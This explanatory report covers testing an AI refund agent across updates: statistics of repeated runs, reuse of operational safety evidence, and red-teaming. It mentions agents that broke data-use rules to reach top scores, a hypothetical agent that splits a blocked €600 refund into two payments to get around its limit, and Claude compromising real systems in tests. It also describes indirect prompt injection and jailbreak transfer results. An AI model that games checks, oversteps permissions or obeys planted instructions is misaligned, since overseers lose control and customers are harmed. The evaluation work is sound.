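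Small differences early in a run can lead to opposite results. In one example, two runs of the same agent began with 93 identical tokens. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

Both runs used a temperature of 0, which should make a model choose the same tokens every time, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause differences. Lowering the temperature can also change how well the agent performs. One model solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0. The airline should test the refund agent at the temperature it uses with customers, even if another setting would give steadier results.

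### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of passes needed for each version depends on how much scores vary from pass to pass, σ, and on the smallest change worth detecting, δ:

passes per version ≈ 16σ²/δ²

The median standard deviation in the 60,000 runs was 1.5 points. At that level, an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 2 points, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, requires about 9 passes per version. Halving the change to be detected quadruples the number of passes, so detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36 per version. Since each pass covers 500 tasks, the 1-point comparison requires 36,000 runs across both versions.

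Running each task more times can't make up for a small or unrepresentative set of tasks. If the airline can do 1,000 runs per version, running 1,000 different requests once each will usually give a better estimate of average performance on future requests than running 200 requests five times each. The airline still needs repeated runs to measure pass^k or to find out which tasks the update broke.

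*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied the same problem by repeating one task many times. Coding agents had to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The study scored each resulting program by the probability that it ranked a late flight above an on-time one. Three agents each ran 52 times with a smaller model and 52 times with a larger one from the same family.

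The larger model scored 0.0091 higher on average, a difference of more than seven standard errors. But if each model were run only once, the smaller one would score higher 28% of the time. Detecting this upgrade reliably would take an estimated total of about 21 runs with each model, and distinguishing two agents that used the same model would take between 39 and 113.

The upgrade also helped some agents more than others. One agent's score rose by 0.0152, while the other two gained 0.0067 and 0.0055. A model's maker may therefore report a real improvement that is much smaller in the airline's scaffold. When tested on flights from a later year, the finished programs kept only a third of their gain over the original code.

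Comparing each version's best result would be even worse than comparing averages. In the part of the study that compared agents on two smaller models, 10 of 312 runs broke the task's rules on data use, including the seven that scored highest. An evaluator should check for broken rules before comparing scores, or an update that makes the agent cheat more often could look like an improvement.

### Stopping a test early

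Stopping an evaluation once the results look conclusive saves money, but with an ordinary significance test it produces too many false alarms. If an evaluator checks five times at equal intervals and stops the first time *p* falls below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. Sequential tests have stopping rules that account for repeated checks.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, applies a classic method of this kind, the sequential probability ratio test, to AI agents. Suppose the airline wants to know whether the new version still succeeds 90% of the time or has fallen to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of failing an agent that is still at 90%, and a 10% risk of passing one that has fallen to 80%. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the running score is

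Λ = *s* × ln(0.80/0.90) + *f* × ln(0.20/0.10)

Each success lowers the score by 0.118 and each failure raises it by 0.693. The agent passes if the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25, and fails if it reaches ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89. The test continues until the score reaches one of these limits. Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail.

On average, this test takes about 54 runs whether the agent is at 90% or 80%, compared with about 102 for a test of fixed size with the same error rates. (Bhardwaj's worked example gives 34 runs for the agent at 80%, but the paper's formula gives 54.) The test takes longest, nearly 80 runs on average, when the agent is about halfway between the two, and a single test can take more than 102. The airline also needs to put the requests in random order, because otherwise the agent might pass the test on cancelled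 flights alone, before it has seen a partly used ticket.

AgentAssay also has a rule for tests of a fixed size. The agent passes if the whole 95% interval for its success rate is at or above the required rate, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, which makes it harder to treat a lack of evidence as a pass. With 45 successes in 50 runs and a required rate of 85%, the interval is about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the success rate is the same but the lower end of the interval is just above 85%, so the agent passes.

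In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing reduced the runs per check from 100 to 22. But the agents succeeded every time, which is the easiest case for a sequential test, and the experiments included no real drop in the success rate. The saving would be smaller for an agent that sometimes fails.

The same problem affects AgentAssay's other main result. Bhardwaj summarized each run as a "behavioral fingerprint", including features such as the tools used and the length of the output. Comparing fingerprints detected changes in behavior 86% of the time, while comparing success rates never did, because no success rate had changed. A refund agent that starts writing longer replies would have a different fingerprint even if its decisions were all still correct. A changed fingerprint, like an alarm from tests of a rented model, is therefore only a reason to look more closely.

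A sequential test would suit the airline as a first check, since it can reject a badly broken version after a few runs. But it compares the new version with a fixed success rate and may stop before the agent has attempted most of the tasks. The airline would still need the full paired test to find negative flips among the tasks involving cancelled flights.

### Whether old scores carry over

This testing would be unnecessary if an old score were a good guide to the next version. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) checked this in *The Moving Target* by testing three successive generations of four open-weight chat model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They used five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety, with 200 questions per benchmark and three prompt wordings.

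Scores rose or fell by an average of 8.00 percentage points from one generation to the next. Under the researchers' assumptions, random variation alone would have produced an average change of about 2.22 points. Scores fell in 19 of the 40 comparisons. All five fell between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, and the score on the truthfulness benchmark dropped from 51.3% to 24.7%. When the researchers looked only at generations with the same number of parameters, the average change was almost as large, at 7.68 points.

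They conclude that a score applies only to the release tested and that evaluators should measure it again for each materially new release. That is reasonable, but the audit can't show how much a typical update changes a leading commercial agent. The researchers tested only models with at most 12 billion parameters, compressed them all to 4 bits per parameter, and ran none of them as agents. Four of the five benchmarks were non-standard versions. The researchers also limited replies to 64 tokens, so a model that had started to give longer explanations might have lost points for that alone, much as GPT-4 did for its quotation marks.

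Fan and colleagues kept only the total for each test, not the result for each question, so nobody can count the negative flips or run a paired test on their data. An airline that saves only a total such as "184 out of 200" for each version would have the same problem after the next update.

### Whether anyone can predict the failures

If the airline could predict which requests an update would break, it could test those first or send them to a person. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tests possible signals on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, including each model's confidence and several measures of how far the two versions disagreed. It covers five updates to open-weight models, plus a sixth update in which the new model was far stronger than the old one.

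Sheng and Lu found that the old version's confidence helped predict which answers an update would break on one set of multiple-choice questions, but was of little use on one set of programming tasks. They measured how often the old version had been less confident in an answer that broke than in one that stayed correct, where 0.5 is chance. The five main updates scored between 0.74 and 0.84 on the multiple-choice questions and between 0.44 and 0.64 on the programming tasks.

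No other signal worked everywhere either. The new version's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. For programming and harder mathematics, adding a measure of how differently the two versions rated the new answer often helped, but the benefit varied between updates. Combining several measures of disagreement rarely did better than using the best one.

These results come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that answered questions without tools, and some of the programming comparisons had as few as 10 negative flips. Most of the signals also require access to a model's internal calculations, which an airline that rents a closed model doesn't have.

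Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. In the three cases they describe in detail, this repaired 29% to 40% of the negative flips when they used the better signal for each update. But it also discarded correct answers from the new version, and only one of the three cases showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 points. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so an airline that had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

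## How much of the old version's track record still counts

A paired test covers a few hundred requests, while the old refund agent may have decided thousands for real customers. The record of its successes and failures in real use, called operational evidence, took months to build up. After an update, the airline has to decide how much of that evidence applies to the new version.

It first needs to know what a clean record proves when nothing has changed. Suppose the agent has decided *n* requests without a serious failure, such as paying a claim that the fare rules forbid. If it fails with probability *p* on each request, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, this probability must be at most 5%:

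(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the airline needs 2,995 runs without a failure. For 99% confidence, it needs 4,603. If one run fails, the requirement for 95% confidence rises to about 4,740 runs.

Confidence in this sense means an agent with a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 would have had less than a 5% chance of such a good record. It does not mean the agent has a 95% probability of being good enough. That probability also depends on what the airline had reason to believe beforehand. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, stress that the two meanings are radically different, although people base decisions on both.

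The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that use is stable. Independence fails if one failure makes another more likely. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2024) gives two common causes: a program may receive a series of similar inputs that all trigger the same fault, or a first failure may corrupt its stored data. For the refund agent, a snowstorm might produce 300 nearly identical requests in a day, and the airline would learn much less from these than from 300 unrelated ones. A wrong note in the agent's memory could also spoil every later decision that relies on it.

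Stable use means that the configuration and the mix of requests stay the same. A record from a quiet spring may not apply in August, when more customers miss connections, even if nobody has changed the agent.

### Keeping or discarding the old record

Engineers call an argument from past operation "proven in use". The safety standard IEC 61508 allows such an argument only for an identical system under identical conditions. By that rule, rewording one sentence of the refund agent's instructions would reset the count of past runs to zero. If the airline handles 100 requests a day and changes the agent's configuration every two weeks, it will never collect 2,995 runs of any one configuration.

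In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) think it reasonable to object that this rule is too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though it is hard to say how relevant.

Keeping the whole record is riskier. Engineers reused a navigation unit from the Ariane IV rocket in Ariane V, wrongly believing that the new rocket would be no more demanding, and the first Ariane V was lost shortly after launch in 1996. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* similarly warns that every software update can make a self-driving car's past driving data a poorer guide to the future.

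### Reasoning from the least favourable belief

Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to count part of the old record. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the evidence. Few assessors could defend such a distribution in detail, and the details matter a great deal when the evidence contains no failures. With the conservative method, the assessor specifies only a few beliefs they can defend. The method then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior distribution consistent with those beliefs would give.

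Suppose the airline is 90% confident, before any real use, that the agent fails on at most 1 request in 10,000. It wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability on exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where a bad agent is hardest to tell from a good one. After *n* clean runs, the confidence is

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

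This reaches 95% after 830 runs instead of 2,995. If the airline had started with 10% confidence, it would need 5,710. The reduction therefore comes from the airline's prior belief, which it has to justify. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. The classical formula requires 275 million fatality-free miles to show that a car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million.

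To use the old record, the assessor also states how confident they are that the new situation is no worse than the old one.

### A worked example from self-driving cars

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. They want to show that in summer it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic events. Dangerous combinations of conditions make up 14% of scenarios in winter and 9% in summer, so they assume 90% confidence that the car is no more likely to fail in summer. They also assume 80% confidence, for each season, that it fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios.

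With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the reported confidence is 0.844 without any winter evidence and about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Those 1,000 old scenarios are estimated to replace about 120 new ones. Additional winter scenarios raise confidence by smaller and smaller amounts.

The least favourable prior shows why. The formula Salako and colleagues published in 2021 for this set of beliefs gives the following four possibilities.

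| Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer | Prior probability | Chance of 1,000 clean winter and 200 clean summer scenarios | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 0.887 | 0.621 |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.301 | 0.030 |
| Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.819 | 0.082 |
| Fails every time | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0 | 0 |

These probabilities fit all three beliefs. For example, summer is no worse than winter in every row except the third, which has a probability of 10%. The confidence that the car is good enough in summer is 0.621/(0.621 + 0.030 + 0.082), or 0.847.

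Winter driving without a failure is strong evidence against a car being bad in both seasons, because such a car would probably have failed by now. But it is no evidence against the car being perfect in winter and bad in summer. Once the first possibility is nearly eliminated, more winter driving can't raise confidence much, and only summer driving can reduce the remaining doubt.

Under the formula, confidence peaks at 0.858 after about 2,200 winter scenarios and falls to 0.755 after 10,000, because a very long clean record fits a perfect winter car better than one that fails once in 10,000 scenarios. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case. Salako and colleagues accept that readers will rightly object to a belief that excellent old performance makes poor new performance more likely. They answer that the stated beliefs do not exclude it, and that an assessor with evidence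 against it should add that evidence as a further constraint.

The confidences that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report are too high for their own assumptions. The prior in the table meets every condition they state, so the guaranteed confidence with 1,000 winter scenarios can't exceed 0.847, and without any winter scenarios it is 0.827. The number of summer scenarios that the winter ones can replace is less affected. On these figures, the 1,000 winter scenarios still replace only about 160 summer ones.

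### When the software changes

In this example, the season changes but the car's software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, but earlier papers by some of the same researchers had already applied the method to updates. Zhao and colleagues asked how many fatality-free miles a new version must drive after the old one has driven 69 million. The table gives their answers and the same calculation for a refund agent whose old version has completed 830 clean runs.

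| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles for the car | New runs for the refund agent (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | About 19 million | About 240 |
| 80% | About 170 million | About 2,190 |

The whole old record carries over only if the airline is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one. With a 1% doubt, the airline needs about 240 new runs. At 80% confidence, the new version needs far more runs than the old one did, despite the extra evidence. This is because the airline was 90% confident in the old version before using it, while this calculation gives the new version no initial credit except through the claim that it is no worse.

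If the airline can also justify 90% confidence in the new version without relying on the old record, that record becomes useful again. With 95% confidence that the new version is no worse, the 830 old runs reduce the number of new runs required from 830 to about 620. No amount of old evidence would reduce it below about 480.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, show that using the airline's beliefs about the old version's failure rate as the prior for the new one gives results that are too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly no worse. Suppose the old version is equally likely to fail once in 10,000 requests or once in 100. With this prior, 1,000 clean runs of the new version all but eliminate the worse rate and give an expected failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. But the update might have improved a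 bad agent from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, making the remaining fault harder to detect. An agent like that has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 clean runs, so the expected rate should be about 3.6 in 10,000.

### Building evidence in stages

A small chance that a new version is unsafe can account for most of its risk. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) gave an example in which 90% of new airliner models have at most 1 accident in 10 million flights and the other 10% have 1 in 100. A passenger who doesn't know which kind a new model is faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the unsafe 10%.

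Early evidence reduces this kind of risk quickly. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the new system's worst-case expected failure rate is 11%, because it might fail almost every time. Ten runs without a failure reduce this to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.1%.

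The remaining evidence has to come from real use. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that developers can resolve the uncertainty about a car's safety only by deploying it, yet that uncertainty is a reason not to deploy it. Staged deployment eases this problem by limiting exposure at first and increasing it as accident-free operation accumulates. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, provide a calculation for this common practice. At each stage, the evidence so far gives a lower bound on the probability of operating without an accident for a limited further period, and that bound determines how far operation may expand.

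*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a formula that the airline can use to plan its own stages. In this example, the airline is again 90% confident that the new agent fails at most once in 10,000 requests.

| Clean runs of the new version so far | Worst-case chance of a serious failure in the next 100 requests |
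|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 300 | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.4% |

During the first 100 requests, an employee could approve every decision before the agent acts on it. To keep this worst-case chance below about 5% across each unsupervised stage, the airline could then let the next three stages cover up to about 155, 250 and 320 requests. A serious failure or another update at any point would invalidate the plan.

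The requests in each stage also have to be a fair sample of the ones to come. If the airline gives the new version only cancelled flights at first, the clean runs are no evidence about how it handles partly used tickets. The airline also can't reuse the least favourable prior from one calculation in another. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a failure rate differs from the one that gives the lowest chance of a clean next stage, and Zhao and colleagues show that mixing them up makes the result too optimistic.

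### Grounds for claiming that an agent is no worse

All these calculations depend on a number the assessor supplies. Littlewood and colleagues say they know of no case in which practitioners have expressed their confidence in "no worse" as a number, although many rely on the idea informally.

Some changes to conventional software give good grounds for the claim. Salako and colleagues describe a system that gains an independent safety monitor with the power to stop it. The new system should fail only in cases where the old one also failed, whatever the old failure rate was. Fixing a known fault gives weaker grounds, because repairs sometimes introduce new faults. In both cases, the assessor should estimate the remaining doubt from how often similar changes have made things worse.

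A new language model offers no comparable argument from its design, because nobody can inspect its parameters and show that its errors are a subset of the old model's. Negative flips show that often they are not. In Fan and colleagues' audit of small chat models, scores fell in 19 of the 40 comparisons. If the airline took this audit as its guide, it would put its confidence in "no worse" at 21 in 40. After 830 clean runs of the old version, the new one would then need about 3,580, more than the 2,995 that the classical formula requires with no old record.

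The strength of the claim therefore depends on which part of the agent has changed.

| Update to the refund agent | Possible ground for "no worse" | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule blocks any refund above the fare paid | The rule can only stop payments, so it can't cause an overpayment | It may block valid refunds |
| A correction to one fare in the lookup tool | Decisions about other fares use the same data and code as before | The correction may introduce a new fault |
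| Reworded instructions | Paired tests and the record of earlier rewordings | The wording may affect unrelated requests |
| A new model | Paired tests and the record of earlier model changes | The new model may make errors of a different kind |

The first ground covers only one type of failure, so the airline needs a separate argument about wrongly refused refunds. It is also weaker if the model changes at the same time because, as Zhao and colleagues note, an update to the learned part of a system changes which failures the safety mechanism has to catch. For example, a rule against overpayments would not stop a new model from paying the right amount to the wrong person.

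Paired tests can show that an update has not badly damaged the agent, but 200 requests can't distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000. If there have been enough past updates, they can be used to estimate how likely a new one is to be harmless. Suppose the airline has changed its instructions 20 times, and later evidence showed no increase in failures each time. By the same formula as for clean runs, the airline can be 95% confident only that at least 86% of such changes are harmless. To raise that 86% to 99%, it would need 299 harmless changes in a row. For most updates to an AI agent, then, the justified confidence that the new version is no worse will be too low to save much testing.

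The airline may have better grounds for applying evidence from one environment to another. Salako and colleagues show that results from a deliberately hard test can support a claim about easier real use. Suppose an agent fails on 1 in 100 partly used tickets and 1 in 1,000 cancelled flights. It fails on 0.55% of requests in a test with equal numbers of each, but on 0.19% in real use if nine in ten requests are about cancelled flights. A clean record on the harder test is therefore conservative evidence about real use. This holds as long as the airline is right about which requests are hard, and an update can change which ones are.

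### What the failure records must contain

A careful calculation can still mislead if the record omits the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They compare an assessor who knows which type of failure occurred with one who knows only that the monitor failed.

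The two assessors need the same amount of evidence if there are no failures, but very different amounts after one failure. In an example with an extremely strict safety target, the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. To regain 95% confidence, the assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as the assessor who doesn't. With weaker prior beliefs, the assessor who knows the type of failure can never regain that confidence.

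This happens because a good monitor might almost never make one of the two errors. If the prior beliefs allow for this, a single error of that type is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. An assessor who knows only that one failure occurred can't draw this conclusion, so using the least favourable prior does not make the result conservative. When the type is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest.

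For the refund agent, "one error in June" could mean a forbidden payment or a valid claim refused. The airline should record which it was, along with the configuration, the type of request, the agent's decision, the correct decision and how someone established it. With these details, the airline can also reuse part of the record after an update. If the update changes only how the agent handles partly used tickets, the airline can still use the old evidence on cancellations.

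Refusals need particular care because a customer who is wrongly refused may give up without complaining. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar problem with cars. If a monitor brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so someone has to work out what would have happened without it. Likewise, the lack of complaints about 3,000 requests doesn't show that every decision was correct. Employees would have to work out the right answer for the refused claims too, or for a random sample of them, before the airline could call the record clean.

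### Requests that are not random

All these bounds assume that future requests resemble past ones, but an attacker chooses requests because they are unusual. Suppose one wording in 100,000 makes the refund agent pay an invalid claim. A record of 3,000 ordinary requests has only a 3% chance of including that wording, so it will probably show no failures. A fraudster who discovers the wording can use it in every request.

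Conservative Bayesian inference is cautious about the assessor's prior beliefs, but it doesn't solve this problem because it still treats each request as a random draw from the same population. The old version's record of resisting fraud is also a poor guide to the new version, because people devised their attempts against the old one. An update could make the agent more accurate for ordinary customers but easier to manipulate. The airline therefore needs to use runs without failures only to support claims about ordinary requests, and to test each new version's resistance to manipulation by attacking it.

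## Red-teaming each new version

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an agent break its rules, to find weaknesses. A random sample of refund requests shows how often the agent fails with ordinary customers. A red team searches for requests that make it fail, so the result also depends on the testers' skill, budget and number of attempts. One tester might try 20 messages without success, while another tries 2,000 on the same agent and obtains three forbidden refunds.

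Attacks can reach the refund agent in two ways. In a direct attack, the attacker writes to the agent as a customer, perhaps with an invented reason why the fare rules don't apply. In an indirect attack, also called indirect prompt injection or agent hijacking, the attacker hides instructions in something, such as an attached document, that the agent reads while serving someone else. Agents are vulnerable to this because the model receives the airline's instructions and outside text as a single input, with no firm boundary between them.

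### What an attack success rate measures

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, showed how much this rate depends on the attacks. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of agents that used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each test, the agent had a legitimate task, such as handling email, and came across hidden instructions to do something harmful.

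This version resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, with the strongest succeeding 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for this model. On the tasks they had held back, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. An evaluator who had rerun only the old attacks would have seen a clear improvement and missed this weakness.

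Repeated attempts also raise the success rate. Across five harmful tasks, it averaged 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance each time, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed, so some attacks must have had a much lower chance than others. The tasks also ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files, so the airline should report each type of harm separately.

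Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and the measurements are valid. They give the example of a study that reported 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an established one. The new method had 392 tries at each harmful request and needed only one success, while the established method had a single try. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would have a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. In their own experiment, repeating plain harmful requests 50 times at a high temperature, with no attack technique, succeeded on 83% of requests to a Llama 2 model.

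To prevent such mismatches, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend writing down a threat model that defines what counts as success, the attacker's goals and the conditions under which the attacker works. For the refund agent, success could mean a payment that the fare rules forbid. The goals could be a written list of 40 such payments, and the attacker could be a customer with one booking, no inside knowledge and 25 attempts at each goal.

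Even with the same threat model, the judge that decides which attacks succeeded can distort the comparison. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − α)

In one of their examples, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second. An update that changes how the agent words its refusals could have the same effect. The airline can estimate both error rates for each version from a sample that people have labelled, and solve the equation for α. For payments, it can avoid most of the problem by checking the refund tool's log.

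AI judges can disagree widely about how often the same attack succeeds. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports an attack on GPT-5.6 Sol that succeeded 8% of the time according to one judge and 50% according to another.

### Replaying old attacks and searching for new ones

To test each update in a repeatable way, the airline first replays a fixed set of past attacks against the old and new versions to see whether old weaknesses have returned. It then runs a fresh search for new weaknesses in both versions, with a fixed budget. The budget should specify the attacker's model and instructions, the goals and the number of attempts at each. Human testers need equal time with each version, in random order and without knowing which is which.

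*How We Evaluate Model Risk* (Hofer, Fischer and Baader) describes an automated search used by the security company Snyk. An AI attacker writes an attack, and an AI judge scores the agent's response and gives feedback for the next attempt. Before each attempt, the software resets the agent and its environment to the same starting point. The search stops when the judge rates an attack as successful or the budget runs out. The agent then runs to the end with the best attack found, and wherever possible ordinary code checks whether it took the forbidden action.

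Results for the refund agent might look like this.

| Test (invented figures) | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Replay: 60 stored attacks, five runs each | 180 of 300 runs succeed | 12 of 300 runs succeed |
| Fresh search: 40 forbidden payments, 25 attempts at each | 6 payments obtained | 17 payments obtained |

The drop from 60% to 4% in the replay is weak evidence of improvement, because the attacks were included for having worked on the old version and the engineers may have adjusted the new one to resist them. Failing the replay would still be useful evidence that a known weakness remains. In the fresh search, suppose the attacker obtained 4 of the payments from both versions, 2 only from the old one and 13 only from the new one. McNemar's exact test gives *p* = 0.007, strong evidence that the new version is easier for this attacker to exploit.

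The airline has to replay the attacks on the old version too, because otherwise it might credit the update with stopping attacks that failed only by chance. It should add successful new attacks to the stored set for the next update, in a separate group so that results on the original 60 remain comparable.

A fresh search that finds nothing doesn't show that the agent is secure. Hofer and colleagues call their score a lower bound on risk because it reflects what one attacker achieved within its budget. As models become more resistant, attack success rates approach zero, and testers need a stronger attacker to tell models apart. If the airline upgrades its attacker, it should also run the upgraded attacker against the old version of the agent. It should repeat the ordinary refund tests too, since an agent that refused every request would pass both parts of the protocol.

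### Whether attacks carry over to the next version

The usefulness of stored attacks depends on how often they work on later versions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models. Participants saw the models under random names. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

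The organizers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks from the weakest open-weight model, Qwen3 VL, worked on Opus 4.5. If the airline's old version was easy to fool, its stored attacks may be too weak to test a more robust successor. Attacks that worked on a robust agent are better candidates for the fixed set.

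The rerun also covered Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. The attacks succeeded on it 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests an improvement, but the comparison is biased because people had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro. The competition now recurs, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. New rounds help correct the bias because participants can search for weaknesses in newer models.

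Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models with both replayed attacks and a fresh search. The tests sent harmful requests to chat models, not agents. Replayed attacks from other generations succeeded against Gemma 3 only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time. A fresh search reached a 33.7% success rate, up from 19.0% for Gemma 2, so a replay alone would have missed the apparent decline in safety. However, the replayed sets included attacks that had failed on their original model, so the low replay rates partly reflect weak attacks.

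Mitra ran only three searches per generation, too few for any difference to be statistically significant. The three searches on Gemma 2 gave success rates from 9.7% to 30.6%, so an evaluator should repeat the fresh search. The paper's first version counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, which overstated the success of replayed attacks by a factor of 6 to 16.

Other evidence on transfer is mixed. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 known attack methods on 12 models and found that they generally worked less well on newer ones. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks on earlier Grok models often worked on later ones with little change, but gives no measured rate.

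How well attacks carry over to a new version may depend on which part of training changed. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models to refuse harmful requests. When they repeated only this later stage of training with a different random seed, the best of 91 attack templates stayed the best in 67% of comparisons. When the models had separate initial training runs on the same data, it stayed the best in only 27%. But the prompts that broke one model most often still broke another model trained on the same data about 93% as often. A broad set of stored attacks may therefore remain useful even when the best attack changes.

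*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports 15,652 jailbreak attempts on each of three recent commercial models from Anthropic. Half used an automated search that adapted to the model's replies, and half used a single persuasive rephrasing of a harmful request. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five AI judges found the reply harmful.

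| Model | Success, all attempts | Attempts that got a reply | Success of adaptive search, replies only | Success of persuasion, replies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.76% | 91.0% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| Fable 5 | 2.72% | 56.1% | 9.7% | 0.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.19% | 76.4% | 12.1% | 9.5% |

The newest model did worst overall, and Franco concludes that users can't carry an assessment over to even a minor update. The table shows that much of Fable 5's advantage under adaptive search came from not replying. However, Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, and a stronger attacker could explain part of the increase. Rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would show how much.

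### Misconduct that nobody prompts

An agent can also break its rules when everyone it deals with is honest. Suppose a customer is owed €600 and the refund tool rejects the payment because of the €400 limit. The agent should pass the case to a person, but it might make two payments of €300 instead. To test for this, the airline can create legitimate tasks that the agent can't finish within its permissions, and record every attempt to get around those permissions, including attempts that the software blocks.

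Misconduct by agents can be very rare. Fortune (2026) describes a review in which Anthropic examined 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three in which Claude had reached the open internet and compromised real systems. At that rate, a test with 200 tasks would have about a 0.4% chance of including at least one case. Evaluators therefore have to search for the situations that lead to misconduct, as they do with attacks.

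Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, automates this search. An evaluator writes a short scenario description, called a seed. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates the tools over several turns, and it can go back and try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcript for behaviours such as deceiving the user or taking drastic action without being asked. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds on each model with two auditors and had three judges score every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per model. Anthropic has since handed the project to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, whose *Inspect Petri* offers more than 170 built-in seeds.

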